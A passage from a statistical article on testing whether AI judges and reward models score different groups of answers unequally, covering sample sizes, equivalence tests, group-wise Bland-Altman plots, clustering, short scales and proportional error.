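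The manufacturer of a medical device bears the burden of proof. A general-purpose judge is harder to regulate this way because its developer cannot know every pass mark that users will choose. The developer can still measure the bias in each group and publish it with confidence intervals. Each user would then set a limit for their own decision and check whether the published intervals fall inside it. Users whose answers differ in kind from those the developer tested would run a new test.

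## How many items each group needs

Medical agreement studies are usually small. *A descriptive study of samples sizes used in agreement studies* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 82 of them and found a median sample size of 50 for continuous measurements. Fifty items per group is often too few for any judge to pass, however good it is.

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5. In each group, the differences between its scores and the reference scores have a standard deviation, s, of 0.80 points. The acceptance limit for differential bias is 0.20 points, based on the largest tolerable fall in a group's pass rate. All confidence intervals are 95% intervals, and for now the items are assumed to be independent.

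### Estimating one group's bias and limits of agreement

The bias in a group of n items has a standard error of s/√n, so its confidence interval reaches 1.96s/√n on either side. To estimate the bias to within w points, the tester needs:

n = (1.96s / w)²

For w = 0.10, the number of items needed is (1.96 × 0.80 / 0.10)² = 245.9, which rounds up to 246. Halving w to 0.05 requires four times as many items.

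A limit of agreement is harder to estimate than the bias, because it also depends on the estimated standard deviation. The variance of the estimated bias is s²/n. Multiplying the estimated standard deviation by 1.96 adds about 1.96²s²/2n, or 1.92s²/n. The total is 2.92s²/n, which Bland, in *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, rounds to 3s²/n. The standard error is therefore √(3s²/n), and the sample size is:

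n = 3 × (1.96s / w)²

For w = 0.20, this gives 184.4, which rounds up to 185 items. Bland usually recommends a sample of 100, which gives an interval of about ±0.34s, or ±0.27 points here.

### Showing that the gap between two groups is within the limit

Estimating each group's bias to within 0.10 is not enough to test the gap between them. The uncertainties combine, so with 246 items per group the interval for the gap is ±0.14. The judge then passes only if the measured gap is below 0.06.

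An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One has to rule out a gap of −L or lower, where L is the acceptance limit, and the other has to rule out a gap of +L or higher. If D is the measured gap, *Equivalence Tests*, a practical primer, gives these test statistics:

- lower test: (D + L) / SE
- upper test: (D − L) / SE
- standard error of the gap: SE = √(s²(A)/n(A) + s²(B)/n(B))

With samples this large, the judge passes if the first statistic is above 1.96 and the second is below −1.96. Equivalently, the whole interval D ± 1.96 SE must lie between −L and +L.

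The sample size depends on the power, which is the chance that an acceptable judge passes. FDA's draft recommends at least 80%. A judge passes when D is less than L − 1.96 SE in either direction. If the true gap is zero, chance can push D too far either way, so the tester allows a 10% risk on each side. That requires L − 1.96 SE to equal 1.282 SE. With n items in each group, SE is s√(2/n), which gives:

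n = 2s²(1.96 + 1.282)² / L²

If the true gap is g, and g is a large enough share of L, nearly all failures happen on the side nearer the limit. The whole 20% risk then belongs to that side, and the judge has only L − g to spare:

n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.842)² / (L − g)²

| Aim | Calculation | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| One group's bias to within 0.10 | (1.96 × 0.80 / 0.10)² | 246 |
| One limit of agreement to within 0.20 | 3 × (1.96 × 0.80 / 0.20)² | 185 |
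| Gap inside 0.20, true gap zero | 2 × 0.64 × 3.242² / 0.20² | 337 per group |
| Gap inside 0.20, true gap 0.10 | 2 × 0.64 × 2.802² / 0.10² | 1,005 per group |

A test with several aims needs the largest of these numbers, and FDA sets the number of participants the same way. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* gives a more exact method using the t distribution, but at these sizes it adds only about one item per group.

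The assumed true gap affects the required number of items more than any other input. Planning for a gap of zero is optimistic, since few judges treat two kinds of text exactly alike. A judge with a true gap of 0.10 is acceptable, but with 337 items per group it passes only 37% of the time. If the true gap is 0.15, the tester needs about 4,000 items per group for 80% power.

No reward model or judge can pass with fewer than 123 items per group, because the interval is then wider than ±0.20 even if the measured gap is zero. With Han and colleagues' median of 50 items, it is ±0.31.

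Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) discuss this "no power" problem for medical AI models in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*. They use 90% intervals, as is usual for equivalence tests. These allow a 5% risk of passing a judge whose gap is exactly at the limit, while the 95% intervals in FDA's draft allow 2.5%. With 90% intervals, the numbers in the last two rows of the table would fall to 275 and 792. The tester should choose between 90% and 95% intervals before collecting data.

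The standard deviation is uncertain too. If a pilot of 50 items gives 0.80, the true value could plausibly be between 0.67 and 1.00, so the main test could need from about 236 to 526 items per group, assuming a zero gap. The pilot should use the same number of raters per item as the main test, because averaging more raters' scores makes the differences less variable.

The test needs the fewest items in total when the groups are the same size. If only 10% of the items are in a dialect, it needs 187 dialect items and 1,681 others, a total of 1,868 instead of the 674 needed with equal groups. Even with unlimited other items, it would need at least 169 dialect items. Watson and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing a model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, in two groups of patients. The total sample needed rose from about 900 with equal groups to 2,600 when one group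 made up 10%.

### Fitting the limits of agreement inside an acceptance limit

A tester may also want to limit the error on individual answers. Suppose a user needs the difference to be at most 2.0 points for almost every answer. The limits of agreement and their confidence intervals should then lie between −2.0 and +2.0.

The 185 items in the table are not enough to plan for this, because they only determine how wide the intervals will be on average. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement*, point out that a study planned with Bland's formula has only about a 50% chance of reaching the intended width. They instead choose n so that both intervals have an 80% or 90% chance of falling inside the acceptance limit. With no bias, a rough version of their calculation is:

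n ≈ 2.92s²(1.96 + 1.282)² / (L − 1.96s)²

Here L is 2.0, and the result is 106. Lu and colleagues' own method uses a skewed relative of the t distribution, called the noncentral t, and gives 110. The number rises steeply if the judge has a bias, because one of the limits of agreement then moves toward the acceptance limit:

| True bias, in points | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 110 |
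| 0.08 | 128 |
| 0.16 | 203 |
| 0.24 | 402 |
| 0.32 | 1,174 |
| 0.40 | 14,307 |

With a bias of 0.40, the upper limit of agreement is 0.40 + 1.96 × 0.80 = 1.97, just below the acceptance limit. If the bias were above 0.43, no number of items would be enough. MedCalc's *Sample size calculation*, the manual page for software that uses this method, therefore requires the acceptance limit to exceed the expected bias plus 1.96 standard deviations. A tester who wants single-answer errors below 1.5 points needs a more consistent judge, since the limits of agreement here are ±1.57 even without bias.

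The usual confidence intervals for limits of agreement also need a correction, because Bland and Altman's formula extends them equally on both sides of the estimate. Shieh (2018), in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman’s approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*, shows that the correct interval extends farther outward than inward. In his simulations, the symmetric interval contained the true value about as often as it should in all but very small samples, but its errors were mostly on one side. The true upper limit of agreement should lie above the interval 2.5% of the time, but it did so 7.4% of the time with 10 items, 4.1% with 100 and 3.5% with 200.

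The tester compares the outer end of the interval with the acceptance limit, so the symmetric interval makes a judge look slightly better than it is. In Shieh's example of 85 blood pressure comparisons, the interval for the upper limit ended at 29.4 mmHg with the usual formula and at 30.4 mmHg with the exact one. Free software computes the exact interval, so testers have little reason to use the approximation.

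Shieh also gives sample sizes for the exact interval. An average width of half a standard deviation, which is ±0.20 points here, requires 183 items, almost the same number as Bland's formula gives. A 90% chance of an interval no wider than that requires 207 items.

Requiring both intervals to fall inside the limit can be much stricter than it appears. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* simulated two instruments with no bias whose limits of agreement were exactly at the acceptance limits. A test with a nominal 5% error rate should pass such a pair 5% of the time. Testing each limit separately passed it 0.3% to 0.6% of the time, while the exact test the paper proposes came close to 5%. Lu and colleagues' method is therefore safe but can require more items than necessary when the bias is small.

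All these formulas assume roughly normal differences, which judges that give whole numbers may not produce. *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward* had the same problem with a breathing monitor. It drew 10,000 simulated studies of each size from existing data and chose the smallest size at which the limits of agreement and their intervals fell within ±1.2 breaths per minute in 80% of the simulations. A tester can do the same with pilot scores.

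### When many answers share a prompt

Answers to the same prompt are not independent. If a judge misreads a question, it may mis-score every answer to it. For clusters of equal size, the design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the bias:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the differences for two answers to the same prompt. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

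Suppose a tester collects 20 answers to each of 150 prompts, similar to the 20 or more readings from each of 150 people that FDA asks for in its draft. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 3,000 items carry as much information as about 448 independent ones. A tester who treated all 3,000 as independent would report a bias with an uncertainty of ±0.03 when the real uncertainty is ±0.07.

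Adding answers to the same prompts soon stops helping. With 150 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, even an infinite number of answers would be worth only 150 / 0.3 = 500 independent items. To match 337 independent items, a tester needs 113 prompts with 20 answers each (2,260 items) or 149 prompts with 5 answers each (745 items). Since people have to score every item, using more prompts with fewer answers each is nearly always better.

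Real design effects can be larger than this. The dental study *Are arch width measurements from Invisalign arch width tables reliable?* compared 840 pairs of measurements from 35 patients. The correlation within patients was between 0.37 and 0.46, so the pairs gave only as much information as about 72 to 88 independent pairs. In language model evaluation, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors that account for clustering with ones that don't. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were only 1.10 times as large. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9, 3.5 and 1.2. Because design effects vary this much, the tester has to estimate ρ from a pilot.

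Clustering can also reduce the number of items needed. If every prompt has answers from both groups, an error shared by all answers to a prompt cancels when the tester subtracts one group's bias from the other's. In the running example, if that shared error accounts for the whole correlation of 0.3, the requirement for a zero gap falls from 337 items per group to 0.7 × 337, or about 236. The error cancels only partly if a prompt confuses the judge more in one group than in the other. The tester can handle both cases simply by computing the gap within each prompt and treating each prompt's gap as a single observation.

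### Testing several groups

With five independent comparisons, each at 80% power, a good judge has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five. Raising that chance to 80% requires 95.6% power in each comparison. The number of items needed per group then increases from 337 to 507 if the true gaps are zero, and from 1,005 to 1,724 if they are 0.10. The exact figures will differ when comparisons share a group, because those comparisons are not independent.

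Whether the tester also has to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. No correction is needed if the judge must pass in every comparison. If one group's true gap is at or beyond the limit, the judge can be wrongly accepted only if that group passes, and the chance of that is at most 2.5% however many other groups there are. For the same reason, the two halves of an equivalence test need no correction, as *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) notes. Adding groups does make a wrong rejection more likely, however.

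Searching for any group that the judge treats differently does require a correction for multiple tests. If there are no real differences, five independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time, and ten tests do so 40% of the time. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies either method to all the comparisons, including any the user might prefer not to report.

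In a third case, the tester approves the judge only for the groups in which it passes. Each approval is then a separate claim, and if the judge is exactly at the limit in all five groups, the tester will wrongly approve it for at least one of them 12% of the time. Dividing the 2.5% risk among the five groups reduces that chance to at most 2.5%, but requires 477 items per group instead of 337. Omar and colleagues also advise correcting for multiple comparisons when drawing conclusions about individual groups.

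### Groups that are too small

Some groups will never reach 337 items, because few people write in the dialect or few qualified raters are available. Running the judge on thousands of unrated answers helps little, since measuring how its scores differ from human scores requires both. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a way to supplement scarce human scores with plentiful judge scores, but it evaluates the answers, not the judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends allocating more of the human ratings to the kinds of item where the judge predicts them poorly, which is also useful for testing the judge.

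A multilevel model is one way to get more from a small group. It treats the groups' biases as varying around a common average and pulls each estimate toward that average, most strongly when the group has few items. The weight on the group's own data is:

weight = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true biases across groups. If τ is 0.10 and a dialect group has 60 items, the weight is 0.48. Suppose the measured bias is 0.10 points below the average of the other groups. Taken alone, the dialect group has an interval from about −0.30 to +0.10, which crosses the limit. The model shrinks the estimate to −0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.09, and the judge passes.

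That pass depends on assuming that the dialect group resembles the others, which the test was meant to check. If the true bias were −0.30, the model's estimate would average about −0.15, which is inside the limit. A multilevel model is useful for deciding where to collect more data, but the decision to accept a judge should depend on each group's own items.

Another option is to add items as the results come in, as FDA's draft allows for oximeters. The simplest version is to recalculate s partway through, without looking at the gap, and then set the final sample size. Checking the gap repeatedly and stopping as soon as the judge passes makes a wrong pass more likely. With five equally spaced checks, a judge whose gap is exactly at the limit passes about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%.

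A tester who wants to check results repeatedly during a study needs intervals designed for that. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that remains valid whenever the tester stops. It chooses items for human scoring at random, which keeps it valid even if the judges are inaccurate. It remained valid in experiments where several judges failed together on about 8% of the items. Such methods give wider intervals than a fixed-size study would with the same data.

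If the tester cannot get more items, the result to report is "not shown". An equivalence test has three possible outcomes: the interval lies inside the limit, lies outside it or crosses it. Suppose the tester has 60 dialect items and 1,000 standard ones, which gives an interval of ±0.21 around the measured gap. A gap of −0.45 would show that the judge fails, because the whole interval, from −0.66 to −0.24, lies outside the limit. A gap of −0.05 would not settle whether it passes, because the interval runs from −0.26 to +0.16 and crosses the limit. A group this small can therefore reveal a large error but is too small to clear a good judge. With the same 1,000 standard items, the tester would need 203 dialect items for an 80% chance of clearing a judge that has no gap.

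## Plotting judge error group by group

Once the judge and the raters have scored every item, the tester plots the differences between their scores. Medical researchers usually use the Bland-Altman plot, named after the two statisticians who compared the flow meters. In *Tree models for covariate-dependent method agreement with repeated measurements in clinical research*, Karapetyan, Zeileis and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which 85% of method comparison studies used it. They question the assumption behind most of those plots that two methods agree equally well for every patient. Reporting rules rarely include a check of this assumption. Gerke collected 16 recommended reporting items, and results by group are not among them.

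A judge that mis-scores one kind of input breaks this assumption, so its plot needs separate lines for each group.

### How to draw the plot

1. For each item, subtract the reference score from the judge score.
2. Plot this difference on the vertical axis against the mean of the two scores on the horizontal axis.
3. Give each group its own color or symbol. With more than three groups, separate panels with the same axes are easier to read.
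4. For each group, draw a horizontal line at the bias and one at each limit of agreement.
5. Add a 95% confidence interval to every line.
6. Check the points for patterns that horizontal lines cannot describe.
7. Subtract one group's bias from the other's and compare the confidence interval for the result with the acceptance limit.

The choice of horizontal axis does not change the bias or the limits. The FDA asks oximeter makers for a second version of the plot with the blood value alone on that axis. This version can look different when the error depends on the size of the reading.

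Coloring the points on a plot by group can make a pattern in judge error obvious. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) plots the scores of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, against human scores and colors the points by writing style. Essays with informal language or non-native phrasing fall consistently below the line of perfect agreement.

Step 6 can reveal mistakes in the data as well as in the judge. A point far from the rest may be a typing error. If the software records refusals as 0, those items fall on a straight line that slopes down from zero, because the difference is then minus twice the mean. A slope across all the points means one bias figure cannot describe the group. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found this kind of error in three models, which marked the weakest work too high and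 the strongest too low.

### A worked example with 800 items

A tester has 400 items in each of two groups, A and B, and has set an acceptance limit of 0.20 points for differential bias. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.80 in both groups, and the items are independent.

| | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 95% interval for the bias | −0.03 to 0.13 | −0.33 to −0.17 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
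| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Limits of agreement | −1.52 to 1.62 | −1.82 to 1.32 | −1.70 to 1.50 |
| Uncertainty of each limit | ±0.13 | ±0.13 | ±0.10 |

The pooled column looks harmless, with a bias of a tenth of a point and an interval that lies entirely within 0.20 of zero. The pooled limits of agreement are barely wider than those of either group, because a gap of g between the biases of two equal-sized groups adds only g²/4 to the variance of the differences, which here means adding 0.0225 to 0.64. If group B made up only 10% of the items, the pooled bias would be smaller still, at +0.02.

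The separate bias lines show the gap between the groups clearly. Coloring the points alone would not reveal it, because the two groups' points overlap almost completely. A random answer from group B has a lower difference than a random answer from group A only about 60% of the time.

The differential bias is −0.25 − 0.05 = −0.30. Its standard error is 0.80 × √(2/400), or 0.057, so the 95% interval runs from −0.41 to −0.19. Relative to group A, the judge scores group B between 0.19 and 0.41 points too low. The acceptance limit of 0.20 is just inside that range, so we can't conclude that the judge's bias is within the limit or that it exceeds it.

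With a gap of this size, about 52% of group A and 40% of group B will pass if both groups deserve the same scores, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 in each group, and the pass mark is the mean deserved score.

### Three possible verdicts

With 400 items per group, the interval extends 0.11 points on either side of the measured gap. That determines the verdict for every gap the tester could have measured:

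| Size of the measured gap | Verdict | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Shown acceptable | Approve the judge for both groups |
| 0.09 to 0.31 | Not shown | Withhold approval, without claiming that the gap exceeds the limit |
| Above 0.31 | Shown unacceptable | Correct the judge, restrict its use or replace it |

The measured gap of 0.30 is close to the top of the middle row. A one-sided test of whether the true gap exceeds 0.20 gives a p-value of 0.04, which is above the tester's threshold of 0.025.

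A verdict of "not shown" has the same consequence as failure when deciding whether to use the judge, because using it requires evidence that the gap is within the limit, but the two verdicts mean different things. Here the data do show that the judge treats the groups differently, since the interval excludes zero, and the best estimate is beyond the limit. A larger test would probably show that the judge fails, and 492 items per group would be enough if the measured gap stayed at 0.30. If the measured gap had been 0.10, the verdict would also be "not shown", but a larger test might well show that the judge passes.

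A common mistake is to test each group's bias against zero and compare the results. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that two Gemini models marked ninth-grade essays significantly lower than human graders did, but not twelfth-grade essays. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the bias differs between the grades. With 400 items per group, a bias of −0.10 would be significantly different from zero and a bias of −0.06 would not, but the gap between them is only 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. To test whether the bias differs between groups, the tester has to calculate the gap and its interval.

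### When one group's errors are more spread out

A judge can have no bias in either group and still be less accurate in one of them. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points in group A and 1.0 in group B, so the limits of agreement are about ±1 and ±2. Suppose also that the deserved scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.0, the judge's errors are unrelated to them, and the pass mark is at their mean. The judge then gives the wrong verdict on 15% of answers in group A and 25% in group B. Half of each group passes, as it should, so comparing pass rates would not reveal that more of the passing answers in group B should have failed.

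When the pass mark is not at the mean, the extra spread also changes the pass rates:

| Pass mark | Deserve to pass | Pass in group A | Pass in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point below the mean | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| At the mean | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One point above the mean | 16% | 19% | 24% |

Random error makes group B's pass rate too low when the pass mark is lenient and too high when it is strict. With a strict mark, the error lifts more weak answers over the mark than it pulls strong ones below it. A limit on differential bias would not detect either effect.

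The differences may spread more widely in group B partly because the raters disagree more about its items. The variance of the differences is roughly the judge's error variance plus σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of one rater's errors and k is the number of raters per item. If the differences in group B have a variance of 1.00 and three raters each have a σ of 1.2, rater error accounts for 1.2²/3 = 0.48 of that variance. The judge's errors then have a standard deviation of √0.52, or about 0.72. The tester should estimate σ separately for each group from the disagreements between raters on the same item.

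The tester can also set an acceptance limit for spread, for example that neither group's standard deviation may be more than 1.25 times the other's. With 400 items per group and roughly normal differences, the 95% interval for the ratio of the standard deviations extends about 10% either way, so a judge with equal spread in both groups would usually pass.

Karapetyan and colleagues describe one test for both bias and spread. When each method measures each item once, the test uses two numbers per item, the difference between the two measurements and that difference's squared distance from the mean difference, and checks whether either is related to the group. The same test can be used to build a decision tree that splits the data where agreement changes.

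They tried the tree on 51 heart surgery patients, comparing finger-cuff and catheter measurements of how much blood the heart pumps. In one analysis, the tree split the data by the size of the reading, with better agreement at or below about 6.5 litres per minute, but not by any patient characteristic. The lack of a split by sex is only weak evidence that the cuff works equally well for men and women, because only eight of the patients were women. Like any test for a difference, the tree can flag groups where a judge may be less accurate, but finding no difference doesn't show that the judge is equally accurate for all groups.

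### Problems with short scales

Bland and Altman designed the plot for continuous measurements such as air flow. Many judges give whole numbers from 1 to 5, which causes several problems.

**Stacked points.** If the judge and a single rater both give whole numbers from 1 to 5, only 25 pairs of scores are possible, so 800 items produce at most 25 visible dots. A dot may represent one item or two hundred. The usual remedy is jitter, a small random shift that separates the dots. The tester should jitter only the plotted positions and calculate everything from the original scores. Sizing each dot by its number of items also works.

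If the reference score averages several raters' scores, the points form parallel stripes that slope downward, one for each judge score. The stripes come from the scale and do not show that the judge's error depends on quality.

**Floors and ceilings.** On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge cannot overrate an answer that deserves a 5 or underrate one that deserves a 1. The possible difference between the two scores therefore shrinks toward both ends of the scale, and the plotted points must fall inside a diamond. Scores that average 3 can differ by up to 4 points, but scores that average 4.5 can differ by at most 1. A group with many excellent answers can have narrow limits of agreement for this reason alone.

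A ceiling on the scoring scale can also create differential bias when one group has more excellent answers, much as a judge's avoidance of extreme scores can. Suppose a judge gives a 4 to one in five answers that deserve a 5 and has no bias on answers that deserve lower scores. If 40% of group A's answers and 10% of group B's deserve a 5, the bias is −0.08 for group A and −0.02 for group B.

Scores often cluster at the ends of the scale. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three instructors marked 1,200 short exam answers and placed 334 in the lowest tenth of the scale and 521 in the highest. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, two judges gave nearly perfect scores to most mathematics answers, and their correlations with the human scores were 0.00 and −0.04. With so little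 variation, a plot shows almost nothing about how a judge treats weaker answers.

**Differences that are not normal.** When the differences are not normally distributed, the confidence interval for the bias is still reliable with hundreds of items, but the limits of agreement may not contain 95% of the differences. MedCalc's *Bland-Altman plot*, a manual page for statistical software, describes setting the limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the observed differences instead.

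Percentile limits make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but on a whole-number scale a small change in the data can move them by a full point. If 3% of the differences are −2 and 3% are +2, with none larger, the limits are −2 and +2. If those shares fall to 2% each, the limits become −1 and +1. For short scales, it is clearer to report the share of items in each group that the judge scores exactly right, one point off, and two or more points off, counting errors in each direction separately.

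The bootstrap gives confidence intervals without assuming that the differences are normally distributed or that the items are independent. The tester draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. Each prompt drawn brings all its answers with it. The tester then recalculates each group's bias and limits, along with the differential bias, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its confidence interval.

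A bootstrap that resamples single answers instead of whole prompts ignores the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the 800 items in the worked example were five answers to each of 160 prompts, every prompt belonged to one group, and the differences within a prompt had a correlation of 0.3. Accounting for that correlation would widen the interval for the size of the gap from 0.19–0.41 to about 0.14–0.46. The verdict would still be "not shown", but the evidence of a failure would be much weaker. Even when the bootstrap resamples whole prompts, its intervals tend to be too narrow if there are only a few dozen prompts.

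### When each item has several scores

A tester may run the judge several times on each answer or collect several answers to each prompt. Karapetyan and colleagues, following Bland and Altman, treat these as separate cases. In the first, the true value stays the same and the repeated readings are interchangeable. In the second, the true value changes, but each judge score has its own reference score.

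When the judge scores the same answer m times, the tester can average the runs to estimate the bias. But the averages vary less than single scores, so the limits of agreement for a single run need a correction:

s² = s²(averages) + (1 − 1/m) × s²(runs)

Here s²(averages) is the variance of the differences calculated from the judge's average score, and s²(runs) is the variance between runs on the same answer. If five runs give standard deviations of 0.70 for the averages and 0.50 between runs, s² is 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.69, and s is 0.83. The limits of agreement widen from ±1.37 to ±1.63 around the bias. The full formula has a similar term for the reference method. The tester needs that term only when predicting how far the judge will be from a single rater instead of from the raters' average.

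With many prompts and several answers to each, the ordinary limits of agreement are nearly correct, and bootstrapping by prompt gives their confidence intervals. For oximeter studies, which also take many readings per person, the FDA refers manufacturers to a method that Bland and Altman published in 2007.

### Published plots of AI judges

Few researchers have published Bland-Altman analyses of AI judges, and none of the four below tests a differential bias against an acceptance limit.

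The plots in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* come closest to comparing groups. They cover GPT-4o's relevance judgments on two collections, with 43 and 54 search queries. One set of plots shows query-document pairs that belonged to a cluster of similar pairs, and the other shows pairs that fitted no cluster. The bias was larger and the limits were wider for the clustered pairs, which is surprising because one might expect a judge to do worse on unusual items. The text gives no figures for either.

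Each point in these plots is a query, and the plotted values are based on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, rather than on relevance scores. The plots can therefore show where agreement is weaker, but not whether GPT-4o is too generous or too strict, because both errors lower AC1. The researchers had to read individual cases to find out which error had occurred. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, for example, people had accepted passages on breathing devices as relevant, but models rejected them.

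**Synthetic test collections.** Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) plotted actual scores in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. They compared GPT-4's relevance labels with human experts' labels on a 0-to-3 scale, using a collection with 82 queries and about 22,000 judgments. They report a bias of about 0.28 and limits of agreement from about −2.1 to 1.62.

These signs are inconsistent, because the text describes GPT-4 as more generous than the experts but also calls the bias negative. Limits of agreement are always centered on the bias, and the midpoint of −2.1 and 1.62 is −0.24, so the plotted difference was almost certainly the human score minus GPT-4's. Subtracting the human score from GPT-4's instead gives a bias between +0.24 and +0.28 and limits from about −1.6 to 2.1. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is slightly too large to be rounding.

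The plot shows that GPT-4 scored documents slightly too high on average and was often far off on single documents, with errors that had a standard deviation of about 0.95 on a four-point scale. The plot does not show the cause of these errors, but random mistakes alone would produce some positive bias, because about 62% of the judgments in the collection have the lowest label, where an error can only raise the score.

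The plot also pools 51 queries written by people, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by an older model called T5. In a separate comparison of how often each label occurred, GPT-4 and the experts differed most on the T5 queries, where GPT-4 used "irrelevant" much less often. That suggests a differential bias, but Rahmani and colleagues do not report the bias for each kind of query. With only 13 T5 queries, the interval for the bias on those queries would probably be wide.

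**Two judges on financial reports.** *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, with each other. Both scored 19 models on two financial tasks, correcting errors in reports and writing analysis. Their scores correlated at 0.942 and 0.939 on the two tasks. The plots showed that Qwen3-235B was consistently more lenient, though the text does not give the bias or the limits. Each point is a model's average over many answers, so the plots show little about how much the judges disagreed on single answers.

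Zhu and colleagues also conclude that both judges favor models from their own family, and that DeepSeek-V3 does so more strongly. A plot without human scores cannot establish that. If DeepSeek-V3 scores DeepSeek's models higher than Qwen3-235B does, either judge could be wrong. If both judges overrated the same models by the same amount, the plot would show no difference between the judges.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, both judges scored higher than people did, and their scores correlated more strongly with each other than with the human scores. A plot of one judge against the other would show only the 13.50-point difference between their biases, not that both scored too high.

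**Exam answers by difficulty.** Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues compared four models' scores with the average of three instructors' scores. Across the models and two prompts, the bias ranged from −0.014 to −0.093 points per question, so every model was slightly stricter than the instructors. They report no limits of agreement for the models. For the four levels of difficulty, they report only the form of the intraclass correlation that ignores a constant offset. For Claude Opus 4.6 with the full marking guide, this correlation fell from 0.894 on the easiest level to 0.865 on the hardest.

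The average marks given by Claude and the instructors allow a rough estimate of the differential bias. On the easiest level, Claude gave 62% of the available marks and the instructors gave 64.4%. On the hardest, Claude gave 45.9% and the instructors gave 49.2%. Claude's biases are therefore −2.4 and −3.3 percentage points, and the differential bias is about one point. Without a confidence interval for that difference, a tester cannot tell whether it is within a given limit.

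## Errors that change with the quality of the answer

A judge can be fair to weak answers from a group and still mark down its strong ones. The group's bias is then only an average of errors that differ from one level of quality to the next. Laboratory scientists describe such errors by writing the instrument's reading, here the judge score J, as a straight line in t, the score an answer deserves:

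J = α + βt + random error

The average error at quality t is α + (β − 1)t. The constant error, α, is the same for every answer, while the proportional error, (β − 1)t, changes with quality. Suppose α is 0.25 and β is 0.75 for group B on a scale of 1 to 5. A group B answer that deserves a 1 gets a 1 on average, but one that deserves a 5 gets a 4.

Opposite errors at the two ends of the scale can cancel in the mean. If α is 0.75 instead, the judge scores the worst answers 0.5 points too high and the best 0.5 points too low. If group B's answers deserve a 3 on average, the judge's bias for that group is zero. If its bias for group A is also zero, there is no differential bias. But with a pass mark of 4, and ignoring random error, an answer from group B has to deserve at least 4.33 to pass. If the group's deserved scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.0, 9% of its answers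 pass instead of 16%.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) uses the term "quality-conditioned fairness" for the requirement that a scoring system be equally accurate at every level of quality. AI judges often seem to fail this requirement. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the essays about 88 points lower than people did, but they scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of that pattern would appear even with perfect judges, because the human scores used to sort the essays contain errors.

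### How a noisy reference creates a false slope

Ordinary regression of judge scores on reference scores assumes that the reference has no error. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two…*, give the formula for what happens when it does. If V is the variance of the deserved scores and u is the error variance of the reference, the fitted slope approaches:

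β / (1 + u/V) = β × V / (V + u)

The fraction V / (V + u) is the reliability of the reference, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between answers. If V is 1.0 and u is 0.25, the reliability is 0.8. For a perfect judge, with β = 1, the slope of the judge's score J against the reference score R is then 0.8, and the slope of the difference J − R against R is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

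The cause is random error in the reference scores, since answers with very high scores include some that the raters happened to overrate. If the average answer deserves a 3, answers with a reference score of 5 deserve only 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 on average. A perfect judge would give them an average of 4.6 and appear 0.4 points too strict. It would appear 0.4 points too generous on answers with a reference score of 1.

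The average of three raters' scores has a respectable reliability of 0.8 if any two raters' scores correlate at 0.57. Taffé and colleagues suggest relying on ordinary regression only when V is at least 100 times u, which would take 75 such raters per answer.

### The false gap between groups

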